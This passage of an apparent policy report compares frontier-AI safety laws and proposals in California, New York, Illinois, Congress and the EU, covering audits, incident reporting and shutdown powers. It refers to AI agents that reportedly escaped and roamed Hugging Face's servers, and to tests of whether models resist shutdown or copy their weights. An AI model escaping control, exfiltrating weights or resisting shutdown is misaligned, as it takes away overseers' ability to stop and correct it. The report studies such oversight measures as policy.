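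*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53's main purpose as producing evidence for later policy. If the allegation is right, the Act is falling short of that purpose. Singer also worked on the 2025 expert report, which Cuéllar, another of the paper's writers, co-led. *Trust but Verify* calls the Act a critical first step but concludes that California must make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

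Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI proposed that California require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The proposal closely describes the breach and does not depend on anyone being hurt.

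### The two auditing laws and the September order

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws about assessing AI systems. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which can assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, who assess whether systems comply with state law, and sets standards for the auditors' independence, transparency and integrity.

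Both laws put duties on the state, and AB 1405's standards also apply to auditors. But as the governor's office and news reports describe them, neither requires developers to hire anyone to check their models, so this remains voluntary, as it was under SB 53. Illinois has gone further and will require yearly audits from 2028, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

The arrangement partly addresses the objection that auditors were too few and too inexperienced for audits to be compulsory. California is now building the supply of auditors, but they have no guaranteed customers until audits are compulsory.

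Newsom issued an executive order on 18 September. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* gives its deadlines. The Government Operations Agency, which runs much of the state's administration, must publish criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and finish key work on the auditors' register by 1 December 2027. With the Office of Emergency Services, it also had until 16 November 2026 to advise on four possible changes to the law:

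- independent auditors on site at frontier laboratories;
- outside verification of the safety documents that companies already publish;
- an independently tested "kill switch" for frontier models;
- a wider definition of the incidents that companies must report.

The governor could only ask about these changes in the order, because a governor can direct state agencies but new duties for private developers require a statute. An earlier order by the Governor of California (2026), issued in March, also dealt with the state's own conduct, specifically its purchasing of AI.

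CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom, described the September order as a change of position because Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and a kill switch. It attributed the change to public alarm after the hacks and the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone, and noted that Newsom is a likely presidential candidate. Senator Wiener, who wrote both bills, thought the governor should have signed the first one. Wiener and the lawmakers who wrote the New York and Illinois laws expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, so on 4 September they had asked the companies to negotiate a shared limit on the pace of development.

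### What the November report proposes

Newsom released the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the Government Operations Agency developed the report and consulted the Office of Emergency Services and four outside advisers. CalMatters instead attributed the report to a panel of experts. The four advisers were Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive who was the first White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield, who studies legal and regulatory design at Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office; and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor and former adviser to the US AI Safety Institute.

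An agency that answers to the governor produced this report, and the advisers need not agree with every proposal in it. That makes it less independent than the 2025 report, which was written by experts whom the governor chose but who wrote as individuals. But it is far more specific, proposing deadlines, licences and powers where the 2025 report offered principles that officials "could consider".

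The state would set minimum standards for safety, security and transparency that large frontier developers would have to meet throughout a model's development. The governor's office advertised standards for "all AI developers", but press accounts describe duties for large frontier developers only, so legislators will have to settle whom the eventual bill covers. Licensed verification organisations would turn the standards into tests, assess each company continuously and give the state their unredacted findings. California could revoke the licence of a verifier that lost its independence or technical competence.

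In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin supports the plan and describes some of its less noticed details. Companies would have to prove that they complied, rather than verifiers having to prove that they did not. If a company failed to prove compliance, a court could make that proof a condition of further development. Companies would report every three months how they divided their computing power, including the share used by AI systems doing AI research. The state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable.

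The cap is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Although one admirer at LawAI, a legal research organisation, joked that the report was banning this practice, the governor's office describes a power to limit it, and the state might never use that power.

Some of these proposals return to text the California Legislature had already considered in SB 1047 or in the July 2025 version of SB 53, which California Assembly staff (2025) analysed.

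| Proposal in November 2026 | Earlier California text | Restored or new |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum standards set by the state | SB 1047 put safety duties in the statute; SB 53 lets companies write their own frameworks | Mostly new |
| Continuous outside checks on large developers | SB 1047: yearly audit from 2026. SB 53 in July 2025: yearly audit from 2030 | Restored and extended |
| State licences for verifiers | SB 1047: a state board would have set auditing standards | New |
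| Verifiers' full findings go to the state | SB 1047: the Attorney General could ask for them | Restored and extended |
| Loss of control reportable even if nobody is hurt | SB 53 in July 2025 counted damage to property | Restored and extended |
| Most critical incidents reported within 48 hours | SB 53, both versions: 15 days | New deadline |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | SB 53 in July 2025 | Restored |
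| Whistleblower protection for former employees | Not in the 2025 summaries of SB 53 | Apparently new |
| Companies must be able to shut models down | SB 1047 | Restored, with tests of the shutdown plan |
| State officials may order a shutdown | SB 1047: the Attorney General could ask a court for an order | New |
| Reports and limits on AI used to build AI | None | New |
| Heavy spending on AI research brings a company within scope | SB 1047 counted the cost of training; SB 53 counts revenue | Restored in a different form |
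| A surcharge on auditors' fees to fund CalCompute | SB 53 provided for CalCompute but no money | New |

The plan would fully reverse three of the thirteen cuts made in September 2025. It would restore audits, drop the requirement that some incidents cause harm before they must be reported, and end the exclusion of contractors, which Winshell (2025) had already criticised in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The spending test would partly reverse a fourth cut, because a well-funded company with little revenue could no longer escape the heavier duties. The test is also closer to the 2025 experts' view that revenue is a poor guide to who can build a dangerous model.

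The agency left legislators the difficult choice of who selects the verifiers and who pays them. LawAI's Charlie Bullock, whom the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026) quotes among the report's admirers, noted that the report does not settle this. CalMatters reported only that California should "consider" having officials assign the work. The choice matters because auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, as a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state Senate hearing. A licence alone would not remove that pressure if the developer could hire a different auditor the next year.

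### Arguments over the shutdown power

The report contains two proposals for a kill switch. Under the first, each large developer would need a plan for shutting its models down, and a verifier would check it. Testers would examine whether a model might resist shutdown or copy its weights elsewhere, and whether an outsider might get hold of the controls. Under the second, state officials could order a shutdown if a company did not act on an imminent danger.

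UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes the limits on a shutdown order. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger passed. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court and ask for a temporary injunction. The Office of Emergency Services would investigate afterwards.

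Wiblin expects companies to argue that the power denies them due process, that California is regulating beyond its borders and that parts of the plan restrict free speech. The limits on the order are a reasonable answer to the first argument, although much depends on how quickly a court hears the challenge. Wiblin's reply to the second is that California can, within limits, regulate companies that do business there even if they are based elsewhere.

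A more basic difficulty is the lack of an agreed way to measure the danger. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised this problem in June about a different proposal, under which a federal testing body would have developed the measures later with the firms being tested. It pointed out that loss of control and recursive self-improvement lack agreed evaluation methods, and that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, officials still had not settled which incidents must be reported. The objection is weaker against a shutdown order, because officials could rely on what a model had already done, and agents moving through another company's servers are evidence of lost control without any benchmark. It is stronger against the cap on AI research, because a company could relabel the work unless the statute defined it tightly, as Wiblin acknowledges.

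Critics of SB 1047 also feared that it would crush open-source AI, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*. The shutdown proposals raise the same concern, because a developer that publishes its model's weights cannot switch off the copies on other people's computers. Legislators would have to decide whether such a developer breaks the law by publishing, or is responsible only for the copies it runs itself.

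The state would also have to learn of a danger in time to act. The agents were active inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days. If a developer noticed such an attack at the start and took the full 48 hours to report it, officials would have about half a day to act. Bonta alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and a reporting deadline has no effect until the company notices. This is a good reason to have verifiers on site and to treat the state's power as a last resort behind the company's own plan.

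### Bills, the December order and the next governor

None of the November proposals is law. On 1 December, Newsom said that four lawmakers, whom he did not name, had drafted bills drawing on the report, and that he would issue another executive order the following week so that agencies could start preparing. *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (Wolffe, 2026) identified two senators with relevant proposals. Jerry McNerney's would set safety standards and make evaluations mandatory. Josh Becker's, announced in October before the report appeared, would regulate the pace of AI development.

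Whether the bills become law depends mainly on Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January 2027, and on the new Legislature, due to take office on 7 December. Becerra called the report "a starting point that I will build on". He promised to legislate for standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". He did not mention the cap on AI research, but he said he would "calibrate further where the evidence says we need to", which leaves room for it. The cap also has the least precedent in earlier California bills, so it may be the easiest proposal to drop.

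Timing could also narrow the plan. A bill that passes in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. An urgency measure can take effect on signature, but it needs two-thirds of both houses. Democrats hold more than that, yet a few defections could force them to weaken the text. Bills in a special session would need only simple majorities. Wolffe reported that laws from such a session take effect immediately, but Wiblin says they take effect about three months after it ends, which is California's rule for special-session laws without an urgency clause. Wiblin thinks AI systems might begin to improve themselves without human help as early as the summer of 2027, and he considers the normal timetable too slow.

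The companies have not rejected the plan outright. Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, said the company was encouraged to see the report advance the discussion of independent evaluation. He had co-led the 2025 working group before he left the Carnegie Endowment for Anthropic. His statement, as CalMatters reported it, did not commit Anthropic to the shutdown power or the cap.

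## Frontier AI bills in New York, Illinois and Congress

Legislators in New York, Illinois and Congress have also written laws or bills on frontier models, but none started from a government-commissioned expert report. They are useful to compare with SB 53, but the comparison is imperfect because they all borrow from California. New York's bill drew on SB 1047, and the later texts reuse SB 53's numbers and sometimes its wording. The California experts may therefore have influenced legislators who didn't ask for their advice.

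### New York's RAISE Act

The New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California finished SB 53. The bill as introduced protected whistleblowers and required large developers to hire outside auditors, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. An early amendment removed the whistleblower protections, and the final law does not require audits either.

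The text that passed was still much tougher than SB 53 in places. It barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", which California's law does not do. However, the Future of Privacy Forum noted that the bill defined harm narrowly. The harm had to be a probable consequence of the developer's conduct, that conduct had to be a substantial factor in it, and it had to be harm that reasonable precautions could not have prevented.

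Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated chapter amendments, which are changes that the governor agrees on with a bill's sponsor and the legislative leaders after the legislature has passed it. She signs the original text, and the legislature passes the agreed changes in a separate bill the next year. The negotiations can last months because, by custom, New York's legislature sends a bill to the governor only when she asks for it (MultiState, *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*). *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) describes the process as an alternative to a veto.

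Hochul first proposed a complete rewrite of the RAISE Act. City & State (2025) reported that talks seemed to reach a stalemate before legislative leaders got some of the bill's strength restored. Hochul signed the Act on 19 December 2025 and, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026), signed the amending bill, S8828, on 27 March 2026.

| | RAISE as passed, June 2025 | RAISE after the amendments | SB 53 |
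|---|---|---|---|
| Large developers | At least $100 million spent on computing | More than $500 million in annual revenue | Same as amended RAISE |
| Limit on release | No release at "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | None in the California wording that New York adopted | None |
| Safety plan | Before release | Public, but not necessarily before release | Public |
| Reporting an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
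| Top penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million |

Summaries of the RAISE Act from the winter of 2025 can mislead because they describe the signed text, which both sides had already agreed to replace. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), for example, gives the old test of $100 million in training spending. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment replaced it with the revenue test from California's SB 53. The change exempts a company that spends $300 million on training but earns only $50 million. The revenue test was one of the parts of SB 53 with the least support in the expert report.

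The amended Act is still somewhat stronger than SB 53. Besides the shorter deadline, it creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, to be funded by fees on developers. According to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, the office can make rules, whereas California's legislature took a narrower rule-making power away from its Attorney General. Davis Wright Tremaine mentions a report that Hochul wanted a flat $1 million penalty, so legislators seem to have saved the $3 million penalty for repeat violations. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* points out that the Act says a large developer can argue that someone else caused the harm, and SB 53 does not.

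In both California and New York, the legislature passed a strict bill, the governor objected, and the result was mainly a disclosure law. California commissioned a report in between, and New York did not. The governors' veto power may therefore have mattered more than the report did. This evidence is weak because Hochul could copy California's SB 53. She also signed a week after President Trump issued an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). That order may have made a shared state standard more attractive.

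### Illinois and the audit duty

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. It was the first state law to require independent audits of frontier models, according to *AI View* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Simmons & Simmons. The Act uses California's thresholds for computing power and revenue.

From 1 January 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement with Illinois's emergency management agency before it can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first counts as large, it must publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an auditor every year to check compliance. The auditor must have demonstrated competence in frontier model safety.

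California had considered the same audit duty, starting later, in 2030, but dropped it. No full public account explains why Illinois kept it, but it was not a reaction to the Hugging Face breach, which Hugging Face disclosed ten days after Pritzker signed. The industry's position had probably changed. In June, according to Quartz (2026), Anthropic called for binding rules that went beyond transparency. OpenAI proposed what the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 into federal law and then pre-empt the states. OpenAI was therefore prepared to accept Illinois's bill as a national rule before it became law, provided that the states went no further. By 2026, large developers also already had to write frameworks for California, so an audit added a check on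 a document they were already required to produce.

MultiState overstates the California working group's advice when it says the group recommended third-party audits. Even so, Illinois made the group's advice on outside checks a legal requirement before California did, though California had commissioned the advice.

A compliance audit checks whether a company keeps its promises but not whether those promises are adequate. The main bill in Congress tries to address this gap.

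### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat who would support pre-empting state AI laws, according to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). Lori Trahan of Massachusetts eventually agreed, and wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to act. In June 2026 they published a 269-page discussion draft that would pre-empt state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, 2026). On 23 July they introduced a separate bill on frontier models, the FRONTIER Act, with four co-sponsors, two from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

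The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and divides developers into three tiers. All frontier developers must publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents. A large developer, which has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, must also publish a framework and pay for a yearly compliance audit. A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period, must also hire a licensed verification organisation.

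At least every six months, these verifiers would judge whether the framework itself is good enough and send the Commerce Department their full findings. The standard is that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Commerce would have to revoke the licence of a verifier whose approved models turned out not to meet it, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. But the developer would choose and hire its own verifier.

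Several clauses repair weaknesses in SB 53:

- A theft of model weights or a loss of control would be reportable even if nobody was hurt, so the Hugging Face breach would probably have qualified, and the deadline would be 72 hours.
- Help with a cyber weapon would count towards catastrophic risk, as it appears not to in California.
- Each day of a continuing violation would count separately, so a document 30 days late could cost up to $30 million, and smaller frontier developers could face fines too.

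Two other clauses could weaken the bill without a further vote. The duty to hire a verifier starts a year after Commerce licenses the first verifier with capacity to take on work, and the bill sets no date for that licence. An unwilling department could therefore delay the duty indefinitely, much as a British minister can by never appointing a commencement day. Commerce could also use regulations to raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not to lower them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computation, only Congress could extend the law to cover those models.

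### Who could stop a model

Anthropic privately circulated its own draft, the AEGIS Act, to lawmakers until Politico published it on 16 October 2026. Both texts would give the federal government a power that SB 53 does not grant, but their procedures differ considerably.

| | FRONTIER Act | AEGIS draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | The Commerce Secretary, by order | A federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request |
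| Scale of harm | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | The same |
| Source of the risk | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons; unsupervised cyberattacks or serious crimes; escape from control | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; escape from control |
| Evidence | A preliminary determination, then a written finding | A detailed case, which the judge decides "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators |
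| Outside evaluators | Commerce licenses them | They register with Commerce and certify themselves |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue a provisional order immediately, and without notice if the danger was too urgent to allow it. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing before the department, which would have to show adequate evidence. The provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on a new finding. Courts could review a final order, but could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. A developer could therefore lose the use of a model for about six weeks before a judge considered whether the facts justified the order. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a deliberate violation could lead to up to ten years in prison.

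Under AEGIS, the government would have to win in court before it could block a model. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds that the judge would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups that sponsored SB 53, objected that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell Commerce, which is longer than the whole attack on Hugging Face took, and the department could start preparing its case only after it was told.

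Anthropic had some reason to want a judge involved. In June the government used export controls to restrict foreign access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) calls this the first use of export controls against foreign access to frontier models. It says Anthropic switched the models off worldwide because it could not tell which users were American. The controls lasted until 30 June. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk, but it would not clearly rule out a repeat of the June restrictions, because officials could give another national security reason. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, AEGIS would bar every other federal body from suspending a model.

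### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

Both federal texts use the same figures as SB 53, where legislators had lowered the number of casualties from 100 to 50. The FRONTIER Act repeats most of California's definition word for word. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) also traces the AEGIS thresholds to California's laws.

In California, the 50-person threshold limits what companies must plan for and report. In the federal texts it also limits when the government may act against a model, so copying a threshold from a disclosure law into an emergency power gives it much greater consequences. A model that might foreseeably help someone kill 40 people could fall outside both federal powers. The threshold applies to foreseeable risk, so 50 people do not have to die first, as some headlines implied. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI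 Safety Bill* (2026) observes that no disclosed AI incident has yet caused harm on that scale, but under either federal text an incident could show that such a risk existed without causing that harm.

Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports critics' complaint that the draft let technology companies decide how many deaths are acceptable. The complaint is weak as applied to the number itself, because California's legislature chose it. The wider objection, that a company should not write the test it will have to pass, is stronger against the parts Anthropic did choose. Evaluators would need no licence, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or say what counts as a safe model. LawAI's Charlie Bullock expected auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. He still called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and said it went further than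 other frontier laboratories had gone, but considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Anthropic replied that the draft put into legal language a framework it had openly advocated since June. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the draft would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments" and called its policies sensible (The Business Times, *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*). Hashim is highly critical of the draft but accepts that it improves on the FRONTIER Act in its rules on company security, failures of containment and the use of AI to automate AI research. Companies also routinely draft bills, as they do in California's legislature. This practice is less dangerous when a regulator can later tighten the rules, but AEGIS does not provide for such a regulator.

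### Pre-emption and the state of the bills

Both federal texts would override state laws on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. This would displace most of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, and block the outside verification that California proposed in November 2026. State laws on child safety would survive. Pre-emption would end after three years under the June discussion draft but has no end date in the FRONTIER Act. In return, state attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and sue over violations.

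AEGIS would go further by also stopping states and their courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Calvin argued that this could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. The provision also fits poorly with Anthropic's position in June, when the company wrote that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". After the leak, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the pre-emption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

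None of this is federal law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed the FRONTIER Act still in committee in September, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027. AEGIS was still a private draft when Baker Botts described it on 5 November. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar came close to proposing their own bill, according to Newsquawk, a financial news service relaying a Punchbowl report. Disagreements with Anthropic put the deal on hold, partly because the company objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions.

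The RAISE Act and the first part of SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's audits start a year later, so Congress could pre-empt them before they begin.

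## The EU's expert groups and the AI Act

The European Union already has a law on frontier models that applies in every member state, while Congress is still debating a national one. The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, more than a year before Newsom signed SB 53, and it covers much more than frontier models. It bans some uses of AI, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and policing, and regulates general-purpose models.

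Experts advised the EU both before and after the AI Act passed. The High-Level Expert Group on AI worked from 2018 to 2020, before the Commission had proposed a law, so the Commission, the Parliament and the Council could all change its recommendations. The experts who wrote the Code of Practice for general-purpose models started after the Act had passed. Legislators could not amend their text, and companies were free not to sign it.

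### The High-Level Expert Group and its red lines

The Commission set up the group in June 2018 and chose its 52 members from universities, campaign groups and companies. They included people from Google and IBM, according to Engadget's *Experts urge EU to ban AI-designed social credit ranking systems* (2019). The Commission calls the group independent, which is true in that its members did not work for the Commission, but some worked for companies that a future law would regulate.

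The High-Level Expert Group on AI published its voluntary *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019. The guidelines set out seven requirements, including human oversight, technical robustness and accountability. The group's *Policy and investment recommendations for trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* followed on 26 June, with 33 actions for the EU and its member states.

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, was assigned with a colleague from the online retailer Zalando to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Their list included lethal autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, and AI that people can no longer understand or control. In *Ethics washing made in Europe*, an op-ed from the week the guidelines were published, Metzinger wrote that the group's chair, a former president of Nokia, asked him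 to drop the word "non-negotiable". Industry representatives and other members who wanted a more positive document then insisted on removing the phrase "red lines". The published guidelines list "critical concerns" instead.

This is one participant's account, but it has some support. Metzinger (2019) had complained in slides for a European Parliament seminar on 19 March, three weeks before publication, that there were no "non-negotiable Red Lines any more" and that industry dominated the text. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, agreed with him, and had helped him with passages that the group left out. Another member of the group, Fanny Hidvegi of the campaign organisation Access Now, criticised one of its later reports as vague on red lines and enforcement, according to Access Now's *EU should ban AI-powered citizen scoring and mass surveillance,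 say experts*. But a text that 52 people must accept will usually lose its most absolute wording, whoever they work for. Metzinger also told AlgorithmWatch, for *No red lines*, that the guidelines were the best document on the subject anywhere.

The softening affected the eventual law less than the dispute suggested. Eleven weeks later the same group recommended banning the mass scoring of individuals, which comes first in the list of highlights in ALLAI's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*. The group also spoke out against mass surveillance and lethal weapons, according to Agence Europe's *Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence takes a position on sensitive issues*. The Commission's White Paper of February 2020 was the next setback, because it outlined a law without any bans. Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, another ethicist in the group, complained in Tagesspiegel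 Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had not listened to its own experts.

### Banned uses

The Commission changed course in April 2021, when it proposed the AI Act with a short list of prohibited practices.

| Subject | Expert group, June 2019 | Commission's proposal, 2021 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring people | Ban scoring on a mass scale | Ban on scoring by or for public authorities, if it leads to unfair treatment | Same ban, extended to companies |
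| Surveillance | No disproportionate or mass surveillance | Ban on live biometric identification by police in public places, with exceptions | Same ban and similar exceptions, with more safeguards |
| Lethal weapons | Opposed | Military AI outside the law | Military, defence and national security AI outside the law |

In December 2022 the Council proposed extending the ban on social scoring to companies, and the Parliament wanted the same. The ban is still narrower than the experts' version, because a score is illegal only if it leads to treatment that is disproportionate, unjustified or unrelated to the setting the data came from. Ordinary credit scoring remains legal, although the Act classes it as high-risk.

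In June 2023, the Parliament voted to ban live biometric identification in public places, without the Commission's exceptions. National governments wanted police to be able to use it, for example to find missing people or prevent a terrorist attack, and the final text allows this. The Parliament did secure bans that the Commission had not proposed, including one on inferring people's emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons.

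The legislators left the experts' recommendation on lethal weapons out of the AI Act largely because they had little power to adopt it. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states.

### The high-risk list and Article 6(3)

The experts wanted stricter rules for more dangerous uses of AI, an approach that Agence Europe's *Expert group makes specific recommendations for ethical artificial intelligence* calls risk-based governance. The Commission, not the experts, drew up the list of uses now in the law. Its 2021 proposal named eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The proposal classed every system with a use on the list as high-risk and required its provider (the company that develops it or sells it under its own name) to manage risks, keep documentation and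 allow for human oversight.

The Council and the Parliament both thought this would catch trivial software. The Council's December 2022 version excluded systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. The Parliament's version, six months later, covered a listed system only if it posed a significant risk. A provider claiming that its system did not would have had to notify an authority, which could object within three months.

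The compromise is Article 6(3). A listed system escapes the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk of harm and does one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgment;
- prepares for an assessment that someone else will make.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. Software that converts job applications into a standard format could therefore qualify for the exemption, while software that ranks applicants by predicted performance could not.

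The provider decides whether its system qualifies. It must document its reasoning and register the system in a public database, but the final text dropped the Parliament's main safeguard, so the provider need not wait for an authority to agree. In 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the registration duty too. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) kept it with simpler paperwork, on the ground that registration was crucial for public accountability. Without registration, an authority would have little way of knowing which systems to ask about.

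### Outside conformity assessment

A conformity assessment is a pre-sale check that a product meets legal requirements. Under EU product law, the manufacturer sometimes does this check itself and sometimes must use a "notified body", an outside organisation that a member state has approved.

The expert group said in its guidelines that independent auditing should be possible wherever AI affects fundamental rights or safety. In its June recommendations, it asked the EU to consider compulsory assessments and oversight before use for private systems that significantly affect people's lives. It did not say in either text that an outsider must approve every high-risk system.

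The Commission did most of the narrowing here, before legislators had a text to amend. Its 2021 proposal let providers in seven of the eight listed areas assess their own systems. It required an outside assessment only in the eighth, biometrics, and even there providers that followed official technical standards could assess themselves. The Commission reasoned that professional certifiers had more experience with product safety than with uses such as hiring, so their role should be limited "at least in an initial phase". The 2024 Act kept this arrangement.

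California's legislators could have given the same reason when they dropped audits from SB 53. The EU's decision is easier to reverse, because the Act lets the Commission extend outside assessment to the other seven areas without a new law, though it has not done so. The Parliament restored a related part of the experts' advice by adding an assessment of effects on fundamental rights, required mainly of public bodies, companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance.

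### Why general-purpose models got a code

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. Legislators added one after ChatGPT became popular. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued that developers of these models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The final law set a few binding duties and left the detail to a code.

The Act places the heaviest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. These developers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act does not specify which tests to run or how quickly to report incidents.

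The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, appointed 13 independent experts to chair the drafting. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards. About a thousand companies, academics and campaign groups could comment on three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the deadline in the Act, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

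### From the drafts to the final Code

The final text keeps external evaluation, with exceptions. The third draft committed developers to obtaining an independent assessment of systemic risk before release. The final text calls for independent evaluations of the model itself, a somewhat narrower task because a risk assessment also covers how people will use the model and which safeguards surround it. A developer can go without external evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exception addresses the shortage of auditors while keeping the duty, an approach California's legislators did not try in September 2025.

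The first draft of the Code listed six risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; large-scale manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The final Code requires every signatory to assess four of these, leaving out discrimination and automated research. Civil rights campaigners objected to the removal of discrimination. Signatories must still look for other risks, including those to fundamental rights, but have more discretion over what they find. Automated research now appears only as a capability that may make other risks worse, although the November 2026 report in California treated it as a danger that might justify a legal cap.

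Incident reporting became more exact. The Act requires reports "without undue delay", and the Code turns this into deadlines that depend on the harm:

| Type of incident | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cyber security breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

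Under the Code, a cybersecurity breach counts as a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt. If the Code applies to a model that is still being tested, the attack on Hugging Face would therefore probably be reportable, even though in California's view it did not meet SB 53's threshold.

### Lobbying and the replies

Companies lobbied over both texts. In June 2023 TIME published a paper that OpenAI had sent to EU officials the previous year, arguing that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. The final Act does not class general-purpose models as high-risk by default. OpenAI wanted this outcome, but so did others, and the paper does not show who persuaded the legislators.

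The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl criticised the drafting of the Code in *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025). They found that the large developers had private workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had fewer ways to contribute. The Commission had announced at the start that model providers would have these workshops because they would have to apply the Code. This is a fair reason to consult developers about whether a test is feasible, but a weaker reason to consult them separately about which risks belong on the list.

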